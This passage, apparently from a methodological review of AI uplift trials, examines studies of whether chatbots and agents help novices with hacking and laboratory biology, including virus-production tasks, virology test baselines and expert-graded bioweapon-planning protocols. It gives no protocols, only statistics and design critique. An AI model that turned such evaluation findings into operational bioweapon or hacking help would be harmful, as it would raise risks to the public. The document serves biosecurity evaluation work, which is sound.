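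The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with frozen processes. RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers running the agents had already worked with the challenges, and a novice might not notice that a process has frozen. A trial that gave novices the agent would show whether they could carry out the attacks.

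One agent also built on progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. Its result is therefore better than it would have been on a freshly reset system. RAND treats this as a finding in itself, because a real attacker's agent could exploit a break-in that a company had only partly cleaned up.

The second test doesn't show that the trial was wrong. The trial measured how much 2025 chatbots helped people who had to carry out the attack themselves, and they probably didn't help much. Participants had to understand the advice, type the commands and work out what had gone wrong. An agent does most of that work itself. But someone who read the trial in May 2026 as evidence that AI could not help novices with difficult attacks would have been mistaken, because the models RAND tested were already available in April.

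Both the models and the way of using them changed between the two studies, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. Running the older models as agents, or giving a new group of novices the newer models as chatbots, would help separate the two effects. Better models may not be the whole explanation, because agents of this kind already existed during the trial. The ARTEMIS study of December 2025 included Claude Code, although it refused the task.

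### Trials that go out of date

The model can also change during a trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was designing its study, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a provider updates the model halfway through a five-month trial, the result is an average over two versions. If most of the novices took part before the update and most of the technical people after it, the effect of the update could look like a difference between the two skill tiers.

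The practitioners propose that developers guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of the model for the length of the study. This keeps the treatment constant, but the model may be well behind the best available by the time the results come out.

People's skill with AI also changes with practice. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use such tools. Tang and colleagues gave the participants in their hacking contest a two-minute training video on the AI assistant. That may be enough for students who already use chatbots. But an evaluator worried about misuse by practised users should train people for longer, or recruit people who use AI heavily and report their results separately.

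Evaluators can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model comes out, but they need new participants to repeat a human trial. Running agents on the challenges before and after the trial is an inexpensive way to partly make up for this. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to use agents in pilot studies, where they could expose badly designed tasks. If a pilot also showed that an agent can already complete an attack alone, the evaluator could give the AI group that agent from the start, instead of spending five months testing a chatbot.

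## Control groups in laboratory biology trials

A failed laboratory experiment can set the work back a week because cells take days to grow, while a hacking agent may lose only a second on a wrong guess. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a program can often check candidate answers as soon as it generates them. An AI system that succeeds by rapidly trying many things loses most of that advantage in a laboratory.

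Fast advice saves little time in a laboratory. Suppose an experiment takes a novice ten working days, one for reading and planning and nine for handling samples and waiting. A chatbot that does the reading and planning instantly saves one day, but a chatbot that prevents a failed attempt saves ten. An uplift trial in a laboratory therefore mostly measures whether AI helps people do the work correctly. This takes practical skill as well as knowledge, since the novice still has to keep samples free of contamination and judge whether cells look healthy.

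Some conditions are easier to match in a laboratory trial than in a hacking test, because both groups can have the same equipment, materials, opening hours and safety rules. But opening hours and waiting times limit how many attempts participants can make before the trial ends.

### 153 novices in one laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest published trial of this kind between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, but they were not necessarily new to biology, since most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects.

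An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Both groups had the same five tasks: using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues kept the tasks biologically separate so that nobody made anything dangerous.

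The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but they could not study the subject outside the sessions.

The control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. Active Site blocked chatbots, AI-written search summaries, email and messaging, and put the two groups in separate rooms. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with their safety classifiers switched off. In exit surveys, four controls admitted using AI at some point and seven gave no answer. By the formula in the previous section, four AI users among 76 controls would shrink the measured uplift by only about 5%.

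Hong and colleagues registered the design before the participants started, and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know the group assignments either. After the trial ended, but before seeing which group was which, the team lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one.

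### Results by task

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three. Hong and colleagues also set an intermediate milestone for each of the later tasks. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, differences and ratios.

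| Task | Reached milestone, AI group | Reached milestone, controls | Succeeded, AI group | Succeeded, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | | | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) |
| Cell culture | 58 (75.3%) | 49 (64.5%) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |
| Molecular cloning | 22 (28.6%) | 18 (23.7%) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) |
| Virus production | 10 (13.0%) | 10 (13.2%) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) |
| RNA measurement | 14 (18.2%) | 7 (9.2%) | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) |
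| All three core tasks | | | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (P = 0.025). That result would not be significant after correcting for the testing of four secondary outcomes, since the simplest correction requires a P value below 0.0125. The test was also one-sided, designed to detect only a benefit from AI, which makes significance easier to reach.

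The timing results make it more believable that AI has a real benefit in cell culture. Half of the AI group had succeeded after about 31 days, and half of the controls after about 45. Among those who succeeded, people in the AI group typically needed three attempts and controls needed four. This fits the idea that AI saves time in a laboratory mainly by preventing failures.

Cloning explains why the AI group's lead in other tasks did not carry over to the main outcome. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so everyone who produced virus had completed two of the three core tasks. Only four of the 14 people in the AI group who produced virus also completed cloning, compared with five of the nine controls who did. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but the chat records suggest another cause. The models gave usable step-by-step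 instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the controls but was no quicker to request the right ones.

### Why so few successes tell us little

Participants had eight weeks to complete three difficult tasks, and about 94% did not. When nearly everyone fails, as on the harder attack chains in RAND's hacking trial, the results can hide any help that AI gave. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

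Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Their largest overestimate was for cloning, which 18.4% of controls completed, compared with the 58.5% they had assumed.

The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on how many succeed. If a proportion p of controls succeed and a proportion q of the AI group, the number needed in each group is roughly:

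n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power. Power is the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation is:

n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320

The trial had about 76 people per group. The formula for the required sample size divides by the square of the difference between the groups' success rates, so a doubling from a low rate is far harder to detect than a doubling from a high one.

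| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | About 85 |
| 40% | 80% | About 20 |

The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would reduce the 320 to about 250, still more than three times the number they had. They calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

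### What the null result rules out

The trial was still large enough to rule out big effects. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates on the core tasks runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. It excludes the 21.6-point gain that Hong and colleagues had planned for, but narrowly includes a gain of 6.6 points, which would double the completion rate.

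The interval also excludes what most forecasters expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of controls and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but with only 17 virologists, the comparison between groups of forecasters is rough.

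Parry and colleagues also asked how a much larger effect would change forecasters' views. If a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A trial with about 50 people per group could detect a gap that wide. Active Site's trial was therefore big enough to detect an effect that would have alarmed people, but it found no effect close to that size.

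The conclusion applies to novices using the models of mid-2025. Participants could use two newer models released during the trial, but GPT-5 only after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The success rates are also not a forecast for real attackers. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, but a criminal could work for more than 156 hours, study at home and ask other people for help.

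The control group's result is useful in its own right because later trials can be compared with it. Five of 76 novices completed all three core tasks without AI. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that novices' basic ability had been a major point of disagreement.

### The estimate of 1.4 times

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

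The model allows for differences in participants' skill. It also assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so it uses the results of each task to adjust the estimates for the others. This extracts more information from sparse data, but the gains in cell culture then raise the estimates for tasks where hardly anyone succeeded. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79.

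That adjustment is reasonable if AI helps with all laboratory tasks in much the same way. In the chat records, the models gave good advice on cell culture and bad advice on cloning, which suggests that it didn't. The figure of 1.42 is a fair summary of the five tasks, and it agrees with the main result that any benefit was probably modest. It is less useful for predicting how much AI would help with another task, or with a whole project in which one bad step ruins the rest. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered.

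### Milestones and longer limits

Measuring intermediate milestones is one way to avoid a floor effect. In Active Site's trial, 23.7% of controls reached the cloning milestone. At that rate, a trial needs only about 60 people per group to detect a doubling, and Active Site had enough. In the AI group, 28.6% reached the milestone, well short of double. The cloning result is therefore better evidence than the main outcome that AI did not double novices' progress.

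Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17 because it includes only the three core tasks. Both counts are less conclusive than they sound, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A few extra people completing the first steps can therefore put a group ahead at every later step. A separate analysis of how far each person got allows for this and puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

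The objection to counting partial progress is that it may not lead to success, and cloning is an example. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last. Of the 22 people with AI who reached the milestone, 12 finished (55%), compared with 14 of the 18 controls who reached it (78%). AI may have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, where they then got stuck, or its mistakes may have mattered most near the end. In cell culture, 91% of the people with AI who reached the milestone finished, as did 86% of the controls who reached it, so reaching it was a good sign that a participant in either group would finish.

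A milestone can also measure the wrong thing. In virus production, 14 people in the AI group passed the final test but only 10 reached the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. The milestone measured a different property of the sample, and Hong and colleagues had lowered the pass mark for the final test but not for the milestone. For the step-by-step analysis, they replaced the milestone with a looser version. Evaluators should choose milestones that people must reach to finish, and report how many who reach each one do finish.

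A longer time limit would directly reduce the floor effect. Half of the controls had not succeeded at cell culture after six weeks, which left them little or no time for virus production. With twice the time, more people in both groups would probably finish. But where AI mainly makes people faster, extra time also lets the controls catch up, so the gap in cell culture might shrink. The best solution is probably to run the trial for sixteen weeks and record when each person finishes, so that readers can compare the groups at both eight and sixteen weeks.

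In longer trials, the models tested are also older by the time the results come out. Righetti notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, with quick written tests of each new model in between.

### Was the problem the hands or the advice?

The result seemed to support a common view that AI cannot replace tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work. Some of the evidence fits this view, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This may be because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it.

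Cell culture relies heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the controls succeeded at it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this rate was much higher than anticipated, but their planning had assumed 53%, almost exactly what they observed. Far more people failed at cloning, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials. A good adviser could make those choices for them.

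*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chat records by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that models from 2026 advise more accurately. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's result may go out of date quickly, because developers can improve a model's advice much faster than anyone can improve a beginner's manual skill. But nobody has yet shown that novices with the better advice finish more often.

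Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite another reply, which argues that trials like this one understate the risk because the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated. The reply claims that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. That claim is about the quality of the guidance, while Active Site's trial was designed to test what happens when a beginner tries to follow a model's guidance.

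Righetti accepts that the trial may understate what models can do, since many participants may have been slow to learn how to use them. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Yet participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence either way, because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

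### Other laboratory trials

Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller or shorter. Hong and colleagues describe them as pilots with ten participants or fewer, or as covering only brief tasks. The UK AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it was also studying how AI use affects success in the laboratory and aimed to publish more of the results. Its published finding that AI greatly raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol does not show whether they could carry it out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found large gains for novices, but on work done entirely at a computer. Chan and colleagues advise against directly comparing uplift figures from such different designs, and recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

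No repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. After seeing the first result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. A trial would need about 650 people per group to detect a rise from a control rate of 6.6% to 11%. The first trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, so 1,300 people would cost about $16 million at the same rate. The true figure would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, as Righetti says.

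If the forecasters are right, a repeat with 150 people and the same main outcome would probably find no significant effect, whether or not AI had helped, although it could still detect a jump to 25%. To detect smaller gains without recruiting hundreds more people, Active Site would need to choose a main outcome that a quarter to a half of the controls can achieve.

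## Expert and novice baselines in written and computer-based biology tests

Testing people at a desk costs a small fraction of what a laboratory trial does. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI paid 57 novices $28 or $50 an hour. Based on the time limits, wages totaled at most about $44,000, while Active Site's whole laboratory trial cost $1.9 million.

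The simplest written or computer-based test gives experts the same questions as the model. Evaluators can also have novices answer questions with and without AI, or have people write a plan that experts then grade. In all of these designs, the rules affect the human score. A short time limit favours the model. Web search raises people's scores on factual questions, unless the evaluator has removed the questions that a search can answer. People paid by the hour have no reason to rush but little reason to persist with a hard question, while a bonus for correct answers encourages both effort and cheating.

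### Virologists on their own subject

The human baseline that developers cite most often in biology comes from the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions.

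For the baseline, SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave them questions on those methods. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The marking makes the virologists' score look worse than it is. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets all five statements in a question right only 22% of the time (0.74^5 = 0.22). The table converts several VCT scores in this way. The novices in the table are from the Scale AI and SecureBio study and answered 60 of the questions.

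| Who answered | Questions fully correct | Statements correct, if every question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tossing a coin | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with web search | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | 74% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% | 85% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 57.4% | 89% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the number of statements varies and a person's mistakes on one question are probably related. But the virologists were evidently right about most of the individual statements, and novices with only web search did little better than guessing.

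The answer key is also a consensus of a few virologists, so a low score means that individual experts often disagreed with it, and they may sometimes have been right. SecureBio found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the key.

### Whether more time would help

A specialist with more time would probably score higher, but no study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence is from the novices with web search, who had up to 90 minutes per question and hardly improved as they went on. One of them wrote that the sources were too complex to understand. A virologist could make better use of an extra hour, though SecureBio had deliberately removed the questions that were easiest to answer by searching.

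Letting the virologists consult colleagues might help more. SecureBio's post describes its author's doctorate, when troubleshooting often meant asking several colleagues. Suppose five virologists each judge 74% of statements correctly and vote on every statement. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 89% of the time and would get about 54% of five-statement questions fully correct. That would put them ahead of o3 and close to Claude Mythos Preview. Real colleagues share some misconceptions, so they would gain less, but beating a laboratory would still be much harder than beating one virologist working alone.

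### An old baseline for new models

Developers still compare new models with the same 22.1%. Anthropic reported 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, in the models' system cards, which are documents describing a new model's abilities and risks. In both cards, Anthropic treats any score at or above the expert average as notable. But SecureBio reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist, so passing this threshold no longer distinguishes a new model from a two-year-old one.

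Differences of a few points between models don't mean much either. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The set of questions also seems to have changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the full test. It reports that experts scored 21.1% on the questions without images, which is so close to 22.1% that images were probably not the virologists' main difficulty.

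Refusals can greatly distort the comparison between models and experts. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses 90% of the questions will rank below the experts even if it could have answered every question correctly.

### Novices with and without AI

The Scale AI and SecureBio study used eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and Python programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Most of the written questions had a time limit of 90 minutes, and the rest had limits of up to six hours. The coding tasks had limits of five or 13 hours.

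The ten alternated between working with and without AI, while each of the 47 worked in only one condition. Controls could search the web, but only with a setting that leaves out AI-written summaries. People with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. The researchers could not detect a control opening a chatbot on another website, but most of the people on the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour with no bonus, so they had little to gain by cheating.

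AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is the odds ratio.

Experts had also answered four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On VCT questions, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 31.0%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. However, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Novices with AI can therefore outscore experts who have less time and no AI, but with equal time, the experts might have outscored the novices.

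Models working alone often did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. About half of the participants with AI expressed doubts about which model's answer to trust, so some may have picked the wrong one. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. That result deserves little weight because a few participants found the questions posted online and the researchers stopped collecting answers early.

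AI also made no significant difference on the longest task, a 13-hour virology design exercise. Controls scored 58.2% and people with AI scored 53.4%. Everyone received the most important published paper and had two hours to read it, which the researchers think turned the task from finding information into interpreting it. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding information that a novice would struggle to find by searching.

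### Many answers from few people

The ten novices on the written tasks gave about 390 answers, or about 39 each. That is enough to measure their own performance accurately, but it is much weaker evidence of how other novices would do.

Suppose AI raises novices' average accuracy from 5% to 25%, and the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If ten people each answer 20 questions with AI and 20 without, the standard error of the average gain is about 4.7 points. Giving the same people ten times as many questions reduces it only to about 3.3 points, because the differences between people remain. Testing 100 people on the original number of questions reduces it to about 1.5 points. An analysis that treats all the answers as coming from different people will therefore understate the uncertainty. The researchers describe how they allowed for repeated answers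 in analysing participants' notes, but not how they did so for the ratio of 4.16.

With only ten participants, their individual backgrounds also matter. Two had studied computing, and some had experience testing AI models, so they may have used AI better than most novices would. One participant's notes mention past laboratory work. Each person also worked both with and without AI over two months, so someone working without AI may have used biology learned from a chatbot the week before.

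The paper's figures on safeguards have a related problem. According to an AI model that classified participants' notes, 89.6% of those with AI didn't mention that the models' safeguards made it difficult to get sensitive information, but the abstract says that they reported little difficulty. All the percentages for the AI group fit a total of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the researchers presumably counted some people more than once. The classifier also recorded model refusals for 22% of the controls, who weren't supposed to have a model.

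### Plans that experts grade

Developers' uplift trials usually ask people to write a plan. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI both published studies of whether AI helped people plan biological attacks, but the models they tested are long out of date.

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited the participants through two contracting companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concludes from this and other tests that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift. It released the model with stronger safeguards.

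The Institute's summary doesn't give the participants' qualifications, their scores or the method of assigning them to groups. It lists no such trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three other companies. The list probably covers only trials of recent models, since it leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had 16 hours, over three or four days, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric lists 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

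| Help | People | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| None: Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | | 4.0 |

A separate control group of six people had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than these controls, but the text of the card doesn't give the controls' average. The smaller differences are hard to interpret. People with Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical error than people with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. If individual results had a standard deviation of two errors, a gap of one error between two groups of ten could easily arise by chance.

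The threshold for notable capability is an average below 1.8 critical errors in the AI group. If errors occurred at random, about 17% of protocols would have none at that average, compared with about 1% at Mythos Preview's average of 4.3. The best protocol in the trial had two critical errors. The threshold doesn't depend on the control group's results, so it measures the quality of the assisted protocols rather than how much AI improved them. Mythos Preview working alone did about as well as biologists using it, so the biologists may have added little.

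Anthropic says that it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. A fixed reference point like this avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed because the baseline keeps rising. But the card doesn't specify whether Anthropic blocked AI-written search summaries for the control group, how it paid participants, whether it assigned them at random, or who graded the protocols.

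The same card describes a second "uplift trial", in which ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. The card mentions no control group. Outside experts instead judged how much the model had helped, so they had to guess what each biologist would have written without it.

### Experts with the same model, and experts without it

To test Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them apart from the others. This suggests that generalists with the model can come close to specialists with it. Seven of nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model, but the exercise couldn't test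 this because every team had it.

Anthropic also uses a much larger expert baseline from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies. Since 2018, Dyno has given 57 specialists a task in which they predict how well RNA sequences will perform and design better ones. The specialists were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Claude got two hours of tool use, a million tokens and eight attempts. Anthropic's lower threshold is an average score above the specialists' 75th percentile, and its higher threshold is an average above the best specialist's score.

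Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold for both prediction and design. One of its eight runs also beat the best specialist at prediction, but Anthropic rightly bases its thresholds on the average. The baseline's age is a bigger problem, because specialists who did the task in 2018 had no AI assistant to write their code, while recent ones may have had one. The card doesn't separate the scores by year.

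### Large gains at a desk, small gains in a laboratory

AI multiplied the odds of success by about four in the novice study and by 4.7 in AISI's trial of non-experts writing protocols. Active Site's laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. The table shows the results that trial would have had if AI had multiplied the control group's odds of success by 4.16.

| Laboratory task | Controls who succeeded | Expected with AI | Actual with AI |
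|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 84% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 48% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 36% | 18% |

Differences between the models probably don't explain the gap. Both studies used leading models of mid-2025 from the same three companies, and Active Site had switched off the safety classifiers. The rules for controls can't explain much of it either, since both studies allowed web search and banned AI summaries.

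The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. SecureBio removed VCT questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, so novices with only web search were almost certain to score badly. Active Site's tasks had no such filter, and more than half of its controls succeeded at cell culture. The 13-hour design exercise supports this explanation, because AI's advantage there disappeared once everyone had the right paper.

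Laboratory work also requires several correct decisions in a row. If novices solve 27.7% of troubleshooting problems with AI and 5.1% without it, the gain on a desk test is large. But if a project involves three such problems, they would solve all three only 2.1% of the time with AI and 0.01% of the time without it, so nearly everyone in both groups would fail. This calculation overstates the difficulty, because people in a laboratory can see that something has gone wrong and try again. But each retry takes time, and novices were bad at recognising wrong answers before trying them. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

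The participants also differed. Half of Active Site's participants had a background in biological subjects, while most of the people answering the written questions had no scientific training and so perhaps had more to gain from AI. Testing the same people on written questions and in a laboratory would show how much this difference matters.

It is harder to tell how far poor advice, rather than a lack of practical skill, held novices back in the laboratory. In the desk tests, novices with AI fell short of the experts in molecular biology, which fits the bad advice on cloning in Active Site's chat records. But Anthropic warns that experts would find even a perfect protocol for its virus task difficult to carry out. A laboratory trial could separate the two explanations by adding a third group of novices who work from instructions checked by experts. If that group succeeded far more often than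 the group with AI, the advice would be the main problem. If it failed about as often, better advice from newer models would be unlikely to help novices much.
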